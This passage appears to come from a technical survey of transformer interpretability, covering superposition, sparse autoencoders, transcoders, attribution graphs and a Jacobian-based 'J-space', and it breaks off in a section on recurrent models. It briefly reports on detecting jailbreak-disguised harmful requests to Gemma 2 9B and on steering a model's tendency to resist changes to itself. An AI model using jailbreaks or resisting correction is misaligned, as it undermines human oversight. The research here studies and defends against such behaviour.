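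Early and middle MLP layers have the same equation. It favors features that line up with neurons, but in the models Gurnee and colleagues studied, only some features did. The toy models suggest that the difference depends on how rare and important each feature is, though Gurnee and colleagues did not measure those quantities.

Their evidence for superposition is also indirect. A probe that needs three neurons may be combining three separate features, such as "living", "female" and "plays football", to identify a living female footballer. The researchers could not prove that the French neuron has only one meaning, because a rare second meaning might not appear in any sample. They warn against judging a neuron by the texts that activate it most. For one polysemantic neuron in the smallest model, 16 of the top 20 examples from 10 billion tokens were German words beginning with "Schönhe", which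 would not have revealed its many other meanings.

Random directions in $m$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, so if interference causes most of a model's loss, that part of the loss should halve when the width $m$ doubles. According to Shi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues fitted this relationship to open language models in 2025 and found that the loss fell as width to the power of −0.91, close to the predicted −1. The fit supports the idea, but it doesn't show that interference causes the loss. Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features and measured overlaps only in the matrix that produces the output scores.

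### Computing with shared neurons

A network's layers have to compute new features as well as store existing ones. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each feature, which normally takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. When the features were sparse, the network used fewer neurons by sharing them between features, and some neurons cancelled the interference caused by others.

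A network needs more width to compute with features than to store them. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit about networks that compute whether both features in a pair are present. A layer can store the answers for $N$ pairs in a width proportional to $\log N$, provided that few features are active at once. But an architecture with fixed depth and precision that can be set to compute any chosen list of $N$ pairs needs a width of at least about $\sqrt{N\log N}$. The architecture limits what training could produce, but knowing the architecture doesn't tell us how close a trained network comes to that limit.

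Researchers can misread such networks even when they built every part. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It had a lower loss than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, so they concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Their design also included a residual connection and a fixed random embedding. In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues showed that these two parts changed the task. The network was really learning

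$$y=\operatorname{ReLU}(f)+Mf,$$

where $f$ is the list of features and $M$ is a matrix that mixes them. When they set $M$ to zero, the advantage disappeared.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then removed the residual connection and varied the loss. With squared error, the network handled only half the features. With the fourth power of the error, it spread each feature over five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activation pattern to another feature's neurons, the strongest output moved to the second feature in every pair they tested.

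The choice of loss matters because higher powers penalise large errors more heavily. Suppose ignoring half the features causes an error of 1 on each ignored feature, while sharing causes an error of 0.8 on every feature. Ignoring half gives the lower average squared error, 0.5 against 0.64, but sharing gives the lower average fourth power, 0.41 against 0.5. So the same network and data can lead to superposition or not, depending on the loss. Braun and colleagues knew the equations when they trained their network, since they had written them, but only later experiments showed what the equations implied.

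### A transformer rewritten as 331 million weights

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied the effects of superposition in a transformer trained on a mixture of real English text and computer code. They made the model as easy to analyse as they could. It has one layer with four attention heads and 1,024 neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, a 256-dimensional residual stream and about 2.9 million parameters. They left out layer normalisation, so multiplying matrices along a path gives a fixed virtual weight. The MLP layer can't be expanded this way, so they replaced it with a transcoder with 4,096 features and kept a correction term for whatever the transcoder missed.

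This gave them six families of virtual weights. An input in the first column is a token or a position, so there are 4,096 + 1,024 = 5,120 of them:

| From | To | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Output scores | 21.0 million |
| Inputs | Transcoder features | 21.0 million |
| Transcoder features | Output scores | 16.8 million |
| Inputs, through each head's OV circuit | Output scores | 83.9 million |
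| Inputs, through each head's OV circuit | Transcoder features | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of inputs, through each head's QK circuit | Attention scores | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters. With the correction term, the rewritten model gives exactly the same outputs as the original. The design makes this possible, and it also lets us predict that the weights will be crowded. The direct connections from tokens to output scores form a table of 16.8 million entries, but two matrices totaling 2.1 million numbers determine all of them. Training can't set each entry separately, because changing one also changes many others.

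One of these entries, the largest direct weight from "IN" to the output scores, is plainly wrong because it raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Yet the model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", which requires predicting "E" after "IN". The attention path favours the lower-case "ely", and the MLP path favours "ATION", which would give "ACETYLCHOLINATION". No path ranks "E" first, but all of them score it fairly highly, so it comes first when the model adds their scores.

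Such an error can survive training because the large weight rarely changes a prediction, so the loss does little to correct it. When "utions" isn't the next token, the gradient of the loss with respect to its score equals the probability the model gives it. If the other paths have already reduced that probability to one in a million, the gradient is only a millionth of what it would be if the model were certain of "utions".

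### Effective and helpful weights

To tell useful weights from interference weights, Turner and colleagues measured two properties. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. They estimate the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to the score of token $j$, the estimate is

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

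where $s$ is the activation at the weight's source, $p_j$ is the probability the model gives token $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the text. Suppose two weights start from an input with $s=1$. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00045, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has one of 0.105. The smaller weight is more than 200 times as effective.

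Helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when the researchers remove a weight, so a harmful weight has a negative value. For a weight that leads directly to a score, again with $s=1$, removal changes the loss at one position by

$$\log\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-w})\big)+\begin{cases}w & \text{if } j \text{ is the next token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the example with $w=1$ and $p_j=0.3$, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.79 when token $j$ comes next and lowers it by 0.21 when it doesn't. The weight therefore helps if $j$ comes next more than about 21 per cent of the time. In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so removing the weight from "IN" to "utions" can only lower the loss.

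The "utions" weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted these weights by effectiveness, "T" came first, "E" came second, and the others near the top were also plausible upper-case endings. But large weights aren't always misleading. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights correctly favour pieces of Chinese characters. Another responds to the ends of French words, but its largest weights favour Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down the list but left some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

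A feature that responds to line breaks in code was harder to read from its weights. It becomes active when attention brings in enough evidence that the text is code. The line-break token itself has only a small weight, and strongly negative weights on other kinds of white space stop the feature from responding to ordinary spaces. Its largest positive inputs come from token positions, but the direct input from position and the input that arrives through attention nearly cancel. The weights were all correct parts of the exact decomposition, but their sizes wrongly suggested that the feature depends on a token's position in the text.

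Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one in the researchers' sample. Weights in the middle were some helpful and some harmful, and the least effective had almost no influence on the loss. Removing the least effective 70 per cent raised the loss by about 0.01 nats (the unit of the loss when it uses natural logarithms), so the model gave the correct token about 1 per cent less probability on average. Removing 85 per cent raised it by about 0.07 nats. When the researchers kept only 1 per cent, roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters, the model became much worse.

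Many of the remaining weights are useful, which is a bigger problem for interpretation than the interference. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48 per cent were helpful on average. Even counting only those that were clearly helpful given the measurement uncertainty leaves tens of millions in the whole model. A stricter selection would keep only the weights that provide most of the total benefit. Turner and colleagues estimate that about eight million weights (2.4 per cent) account for 90 per cent of the benefit, and about 45 million (13.6 per cent) account for 99 per cent. Both counts are larger than the 2.9 million parameters the researchers started with.

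The researchers could calculate every virtual weight from the model's matrices and transcoder, but they needed text to find out which weights matter. Their two measures, effectiveness and helpfulness, depend on how often a source is active and which tokens are likely at that moment, and neither quantity appears in the weight. They estimated effectiveness from 537 million tokens and helpfulness, for their samples, from a billion. Helpfulness takes so much computation for weights that don't lead directly to the output that they did not measure it for every weight, even in this tiny model.

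Turner and colleagues doubt that a better measure of importance would make the model much simpler, because so many of the weights are helpful. They suspect that they divided the model into the wrong units. Their transcoder still has several polysemantic features, and each of the four heads probably has more than one role. Tokens may also be the wrong unit, even though their meanings are clear. For example, the model may group tokens by language or part of speech and apply one rule, such as "a token that ends a word leads to a token that begins one". In a table of individual tokens, that rule would appear as a vast number of separate helpful weights.

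## Learned features in large models

Turner and colleagues suspected that they had divided their tiny transformer into the wrong units. Many researchers had long thought the same of neurons, so they record a model's activations and train a second network to find directions that are easier to interpret than single neurons. Researchers can't derive these directions from the transformer's equations, but the equations help them decide where to record and calculate how one direction affects another.

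### A dictionary for one layer

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues tried this on a one-layer transformer. The algebra of Elhage and colleagues already covered everything in such a model except the MLP layer, which had 512 neurons in this case. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on 8 billion recorded lists of neuron activations. If $x$ is one such list, the autoencoder computes a strength $f_i$ for each feature and then rebuilds the list:

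$$f_i(x)=\operatorname{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big)_i,\qquad \hat x=b_d+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

Training chooses the matrix $W_e$, the offsets $b_d$ and $b_e$, and the directions $d_i$, which all have length 1. It minimises the average of

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises each feature in proportion to its strength, so most strengths end up at zero. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096 features, eight for every neuron.

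Researchers chose the sparse autoencoder partly because they knew how an MLP layer works. Stronger algorithms for finding sparse directions exist, but they might recover features that the model cannot read. The autoencoder computes each feature's strength with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, much as a neuron would. Training the autoencoder otherwise uses little knowledge of the transformer's design, and the same loss would work on activations from any network.

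One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98 per cent of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron responded similarly. The feature's direction had sizeable entries for 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity best matched the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

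To compare features with neurons more generally, one of the researchers scored a small sample of 162 features and neurons for interpretability, without knowing which was which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation, not just the strongest responses. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. In an automated test, Claude used descriptions of features and neurons to judge which tokens each would make more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, where guessing would give 50.

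An autoencoder trained only on activations could find patterns in the text that the model never uses. Bricken and colleagues checked for this using the transformer's equations. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output scores is almost linear, so they estimated it by multiplying the feature's direction by the MLP's output matrix and the unembedding. A feature that responds to Arabic text raised the scores of pieces of Arabic characters. The autoencoder was trained without those two matrices, so this agreement was independent evidence that the model uses the feature.

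The features also left out some of what the MLP layer computes. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the loss 21% as much as deleting the layer did. A dictionary with 131,072 features reduced this to 5.5%, but that is far more features than anyone could inspect by hand, and the model had only 512 neurons.

### Replacing the MLP layers

An SAE describes the activations at one place in a model. Tracing a computation through several layers also requires knowing how features in one layer produce features in the next, and the MLP's activation function makes this hard to work out, as it did in the path expansion of 2021. A transcoder avoids this problem by learning to produce an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features replace the layer's neurons.

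Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature strengths and the reconstructed MLP output are

$$a^{\ell}=\operatorname{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'} .$$

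JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The training loss adds up the squared errors of all the layers and a sparsity penalty,

$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell,i}\tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert w_i^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\big),$$

where $w_i^\ell$ joins together everything that feature $i$ writes to any layer. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million, with 235 active.

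After the researchers replaced all the MLP layers in the 18-layer model in this way, it chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded the easy cases. Even so, the replacement was too inaccurate to use in place of the original. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add back the exact difference between each MLP output and its reconstruction. The corrected version gives the same outputs as the original on that prompt, but the corrections are not interpretable.

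### Fixing attention to get exact effects

Attention and normalisation are the remaining obstacles to an exact calculation. As in the 2021 algebra, both become linear if the attention weights and the normalisation divisors stay constant, so Ameisen and colleagues record these values on one prompt and hold them fixed. Every step between one feature's output and the next feature's input is then linear.

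Suppose a feature at "best" in the apple pie sentence has a strength of 2 and writes along direction $d$. A head at "apple" attends to "best" with a weight of 0.6, and a later feature at "apple" reads along direction $e$. If $e^\top W_{OV}\,d$ is 0.5 once the fixed divisors are included, the contribution through this head is

$$2\times0.6\times0.5=0.6 .$$

Doubling the first feature's strength would double the contribution, provided that the attention weight stayed at 0.6. In the full calculation, the effect of feature $s$ on feature $t$ adds up every such path:

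$$a_s\sum_{\ell}\,(d_s^{\,\ell})^\top P_{\ell}\; e_t .$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector that feature $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and the matrix $P_\ell$ combines all routes from there to the layer where feature $t$ reads, both directly along the residual stream and through attention heads. A feature's input is exactly the sum of these contributions from earlier features, the tokens and the correction terms, plus a constant. An attribution graph shows the contributions as arrows in a network of features.

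To make this calculation, researchers need to know from the transformer's equations that components add to a shared stream, that a head's output is linear once its attention is fixed, and which matrices to multiply. The graph's meaning comes from what training supplied, including the directions $d$ and $e$, the attention weights and the texts people use to label the features.

The arrows omit any effect one feature has on another by changing where a head attends. Kamath and colleagues tried to fill this gap by analyzing attention scores in terms of features.

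### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might identify the state and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used an attribution graph to find out which.

Researchers sorted the features by hand into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, the word "capital" activated "say a capital", and both routes led to "say Austin". The graph also showed a shortcut from Dallas to the answer that bypassed Texas, so the model seemed to use the shortcut and the route through Texas at once.

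The researchers then tested this on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made it output answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento".

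The last result is hard to explain unless the model uses an intermediate representation of the state. Some of the other agreement is weaker evidence, because the researchers hold activations at altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's answer as the most important test.

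Researchers could expect from the transformer's design that attention heads would move information from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but they had no reason to expect from the equations that the model would represent Texas along the way.

### Why addition needs an intermediate step

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues could derive part of the circuit's structure. A feature's input is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, if attention is fixed. Write $g(a,b)$ for that input when the numbers are $a$ and $b$. Then

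$$g(1,4)+g(2,3)=g(1,3)+g(2,4).$$

The model can't compute a general "the sum is 5" feature in one step from separate features for the two numbers. Such a feature would have to respond to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, those pairs give it the same total input as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so if both are above its threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well. The feature would therefore also respond to a pair that doesn't add up to 5. Google DeepMind's team used the same argument to show that recalling an athlete's sport requires a non-linear step.

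Haiku has features that respond to particular pairs of final digits. One group is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes sums that end in 5. A separate route estimates that the sum is around 92, and together they select 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 that the same logic would predict.

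The design requires an intermediate step but does not determine which one, and the small networks trained on modular addition used circles instead of pairs of endings. The two accounts may overlap. Ameisen and colleagues cite Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that language models represent numbers partly by their remainders, in a way consistent with the Clock. Ameisen and colleagues regard their own features as high- and low-precision versions of that method.

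Tests on addition also showed that feature labels can be unreliable. The researchers could test every feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and they found that they had mislabelled several when they relied on ordinary text. For example, they had labelled one "6 plus 9" feature as "the sum ends in 5". No such complete test exists for most topics.

The method helped less with the athletes. When the 18-layer model recalls that Michael Jordan plays basketball, the graph contains a layer-1 feature that already responds to the full name, along with features for other celebrities and several polysemantic ones. Ameisen and colleagues grouped these together and could then trace the path from the name to "basketball", but they had not explained how the neurons look up the fact, the question Google DeepMind's team had wanted to answer.

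### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their published examples as successes but say each captures only a small part of what the model does. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, have since replicated and extended the method, so its results do not depend on one company's models.

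Poor reconstruction is one reason for the failures. The largest transcoders had a normalised error of about 11.5 per cent on the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent on Haiku. In a graph, this error appears as nodes that affect features but have no causes in the graph. When a user asked Haiku, in a message full of scrambled letters and capitals, to write malware, nearly all the nodes on those words were error nodes. The researchers could see features that led the model to refuse, but not what in the message had activated them.

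The graphs also show only active features, but an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. To explain why the model answered a question about someone it had no information about, researchers need to find what switched these features off. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant features by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

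A transcoder can also reproduce a layer's output by a different route from the model's. Suppose one MLP layer computes A from the input and a later layer computes B from A. A faithful transcoder would use one feature for each step. A cross-layer transcoder could use a single early feature that writes both outputs. If each output has length 1 and $c=1$, the sparsity penalty is

$$2\tanh(1)\approx1.52\ \text{ for two features},\qquad \tanh(\sqrt2)\approx0.89\ \text{ for one.}$$

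Training therefore favours the shortcut, and the graph shows one step where the model takes two. Researchers have observed cross-layer transcoders merging steps this way in a toy model whose logical steps they knew. Ameisen and colleagues suspected something similar in their own graphs. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a transcoder trained separately on each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in turn, while the cross-layer version did not. Shorter graphs make the method practical because they are easier to read, but they also make it less trustworthy.

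Ameisen and colleagues measured the problem by making the same changes in the original model and in the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over further layers. For individual pairs of features, the strength of influence in a graph still predicted reasonably well how much removing the earlier feature affected the later one, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The graphs are therefore better for finding a mechanism to test than for predicting the exact effect of a change.

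### Features that depend on the dictionary

Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Each "say during" feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger dictionaries produced narrower features, an effect called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues had seen it earlier in a dictionary with more than 100 features for the word "the" in different contexts.

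In feature absorption, a narrow feature activates in place of a general one on some of the inputs the general one should cover. For example, a feature for US cities might not activate on New York or Los Angeles. This can happen because absorption lowers the sparsity penalty in the SAE's loss. Suppose the model represents "US city" and "Los Angeles" in two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. Two separate features incur a penalty of $2\lambda$. One feature pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with a strength of $\sqrt2$, so its penalty is only about $1.41\lambda$. The general feature then does not activate on Los Angeles, even though the model still represents Los Angeles as a US city.

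Dictionaries can also differ between training runs. Bricken and colleagues compared two transformers with different random starting weights and found close matches for the features they had studied in detail, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.92. But they had chosen those features because they were easy to analyse. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the SAEs' random starting weights. The dictionaries shared only about 30 per cent of their features. Llama's design and weights were the same in every run, so the differences came from the interpretation method.

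Neurons, unlike learned features, don't change when someone repeats the analysis. Ameisen and colleagues found that features outperformed neurons on all their measures of interpretability and accuracy. But Arora and colleagues later found that neurons describe a computation just as sparsely as SAE features, which suggests that the features' advantage is smaller for tracing circuits. Researchers may reasonably prefer learned features for some questions and neurons for others, so neither is likely to be the model's single correct set of units.

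### A simpler detector

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a practical problem, where the right answers were known. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in 2025 on detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open chat model. They compared SAE features with a linear probe, which learns one direction $w$ and an offset $b$ from labelled examples and estimates the probability that a request is harmful as

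$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h+b)}},$$

where $h$ is the residual stream. To make the test harder, they disguised harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They also made harmless requests out of alarming text, for example by asking how many words it contained. The final test used different datasets and disguises from those in training.

The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. The SAE classifiers did worse, although the team had expected them to do well on those examples because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A combination of about 20 could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar examples, and further training of the SAE on chat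 data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat x$ also did worse than one trained on the original stream, so the SAE had discarded relevant information.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* likewise found that SAE probes did not consistently beat simpler methods under difficult conditions. Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority, citing several such results and problems like absorption and features that often fail to respond when they should, but they did not call SAEs useless. SAE features had helped them notice that harmful and harmless examples in their data were formatted differently, for instance in whether they ended in brackets, though they thought they could have found this by other means.

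Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that the experiment did not test how well SAEs decompose activations. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce better classifiers, because its concepts need not match the categories in a dataset. Another participant gave the example of a model whose own concept is close to, but not quite, what people mean by harmful intent. A probe trained on people's labels can find the direction that best fits those labels, while an SAE might correctly find the model's concept and score worse.

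A member of the DeepMind team answered that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that a small gap would have been acceptable but a large one suggested the SAE had missed the right concepts. Marks would rather test whether people can use their understanding of features to correct a model. He and his colleagues had earlier removed gender-related features from a classifier meant to identify people's professions, without needing examples that separated gender from profession. He acknowledged that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

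The probe result is strong evidence against using SAEs as detectors when labelled examples are available. It is less relevant to attribution graphs, which are meant to suggest intermediate steps that nobody has labelled. Neither detector relied much on knowing the transformer's design. The team needed to know where the residual stream was, but they found by experiment that layer 20 worked best. The simpler method, which performed better, did not decompose the stream.

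### Counting characters along a curve

SAEs and transcoders represent each feature as a single direction. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break, a quantity that is awkward to describe this way. In text with a fixed line width, the model predicts a line break when the next word won't fit. It receives tokens, not letters, so it has to learn how long each token is, add up the lengths and compare the total with the width of earlier lines.

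A linear probe could read the character count from the stream after layer 1 almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.985), but the model's representation of the count used several dimensions. The stream's averages for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. A probe can still read the count along one direction of such a curve, just as height alone shows how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase.

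The curve lies in six dimensions and keeps nearby counts similar and distant ones mostly distinguishable. There is some interference, since counts that are far apart can still point in partly similar directions. If the counts lay along a straight line instead, a neuron or head reading along it could respond more strongly as the count rises, but couldn't single out counts near 45. Giving each count its own direction would solve this but take up 150 dimensions.

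The learned dictionary represented the curve with ten features, each active over a range of counts. One responded to roughly 35 to 55 characters and the next to 45 to 65. The researchers could reconstruct the whole curve well by combining two or three neighbouring features. The features were valid, but they split one continuous quantity into ten pieces and turned every calculation with it into many interactions between those pieces. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax".

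The QK formula helps explain how heads use the curve. For a simplified version, place both the character count $c$ and the line width $w$ on a circle, with 2 degrees for each character. A head whose QK matrix rotates one circle relative to the other can produce the score

$$\cos\big(2^\circ\,(w-c-\delta)\big),$$

which is highest when exactly $\delta$ characters remain. With $\delta=5$ and a width of 50, the score is 1 at a count of 45 and 0.64 at a count of 20. The real curve is more complicated, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate it in this way. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the space left. The model represents that space and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions, so a single linear boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

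Tests on the model supported this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace greatly increased the loss on line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. Replacing the representation of one count with that of another within that subspace changed where the model broke the line.

No one would have found the curve by reading the equations, which have no term for characters. Once the researchers knew about the curve, they could use the formula for a head to work out what to look for in its weights. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that a small transformer trained on the same kind of task develops such a curve abruptly, at about the time it starts to predict line breaks accurately. Early in training, removing the corresponding subspace has no effect.

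The dictionary was also useful as a starting point. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried probing and patching without it and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model did not represent cleanly. They could describe the curve only because they could measure character counts directly, whereas nobody knows what scale to use for something like the tone of a conversation.

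### Dividing the weights

Dictionaries of activations leave a model's weights in the architecture's units, whereas parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves. Braun and colleagues proposed it in 2025, in the same work as the 50-neuron network that later turned out to have learned a different task. They argue that neurons, heads and layers are not the natural units of a network's computation, because one mechanism may occupy parts of several layers and one neuron may take part in many mechanisms.

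If $\theta$ is the full list of a network's weights, the method looks for components that add up to it:

$$\theta=\sum_c P_c .$$

Each component is a list of numbers as long as $\theta$ and may have non-zero entries anywhere in the network. Training favours simple components and tries to use only a few of them on any one input. For example, the attention head that Luger and colleagues studied attended to line breaks, to the two halves of a year and to pieces of split words. If parameter decomposition found one component for each of these jobs, researchers could remove the line-break and split-word components on a text full of years without changing the output.

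The components reproduce the original weights instead of approximating activations, so a successful decomposition would avoid the unexplained error that SAEs and transcoders leave. It would also explain computation directly, because the components are pieces of the matrices that perform it. The transformer's design supplies the equations for running the network with some components removed, but how to divide the weights has to be learned entirely by training on data.

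Braun and colleagues first demonstrated the method on toy models, where they thought they knew the right answer. The 50-neuron network shows how easily that assumption could be wrong. If researchers misunderstand what a small network learned, a decomposition that matches their expectations is weak evidence that the method works. The original method is also hard to scale because every component is as large as the whole network.

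### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers presented a dictionary that they calculate from the model instead of training it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* takes the dictionary's directions from the Jacobian lens. For layer $\ell$, the researchers average the derivatives of the final stream over positions and 1,000 prompts:

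$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t .$$

The average $J_\ell$ includes later positions $t'$ as well as the current one, so it captures words the model might output later. Multiplying it by the unembedding $W_U$ gives $W_UJ_\ell$, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to output that token.

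There are more of these directions than the stream has dimensions, so the same vector can be built from many combinations of them. As with an SAE, the researchers look for combinations with only a few active directions, and they call the vectors that can be built this way the J-space. The number of directions allowed is somewhat arbitrary.

The transformer's design contributes more here than it does for a sparse autoencoder. It provides the derivatives, the unembedding and even the labels, since each direction already belongs to a token. The trained weights and the sample of text determine what the directions are and when they become active. Relying on the vocabulary is also a limitation, because many concepts don't correspond to a single token.

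The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting. Midway through the count, the lens showed "halfway", and later "done", although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but had trouble with complex reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares these representations to the thoughts people can describe and deliberately control.

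The comparison comes from global workspace theory, an account of the brain in which many specialised processes share a small amount of widely available information. The lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output, so their effect on its reports is unsurprising. Their effect on reasoning is more informative, because neither the lens's definition nor the transformer's architecture requires it. In the brain, the theory relies on signals that circulate between regions, whereas a transformer's layers run once in order for each token. The residual stream gives every later layer access to the same vector, which would make a workspace possible, but it gives that access to all information equally. According to the study, most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, so training must have given this small part its special role.

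The researchers also used the idea to predict the effect of a new kind of training. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say when interrupted should also change how it behaves when uninterrupted. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved without the interruption, though it hadn't been directly trained for that. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space during these uninterrupted runs, and removing them undid most of the improvement.

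## Other architectures, random weights and known programs

Researchers studying a trained transformer see the effects of its design and its training together. They can partly separate the two by trying their methods on networks with other designs, untrained transformers, and networks whose algorithm they already know.

### Language models without attention heads

Mamba and RWKV are recurrent language models. They read a text one token at a time and keep a summary of fixed size, called the state, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token. A Mamba layer moves information between positions in two ways. A short convolution mixes each token with the few just before it, and a state-space model carries information further. For one channel of that model, with input $x_t$ and output $y_t$ at position $t$,

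$$h_t = a_t\odot h_{t-1}+b_t\,x_t,\qquad y_t=c_t^\top h_t+D\,x_t ,$$

where $h_t$ is the state and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The layer computes $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ from the text. The entries of $a_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how quickly the state forgets. Mamba has no attention heads and no separate MLP layers, but every layer still adds its output to a residual stream.

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three methods on recurrent models. One was steering, which means adding a vector to the stream to change the model's behaviour. To get the vector, they averaged the activations for answers that show a certain behaviour, such as resisting changes to oneself, and subtracted the average for answers that don't. The effects were often smaller than in transformers, although they had expected recurrent models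 to be easier to steer because of their compact state. In a Mamba model, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a transformer of similar size.

The tuned lens, which reads a prediction from the middle of a network, also worked in Mamba and RWKV. As in transformers, it predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer and improved steadily with depth. Paulo and colleagues point out that it depends on only one feature of the design, which is that each layer normalises what it reads from the stream and then adds its output back. Nearly all recent transformers share this feature, but the original transformer of 2017 normalised after each addition, so the lens may suit it less well than it suits Mamba.

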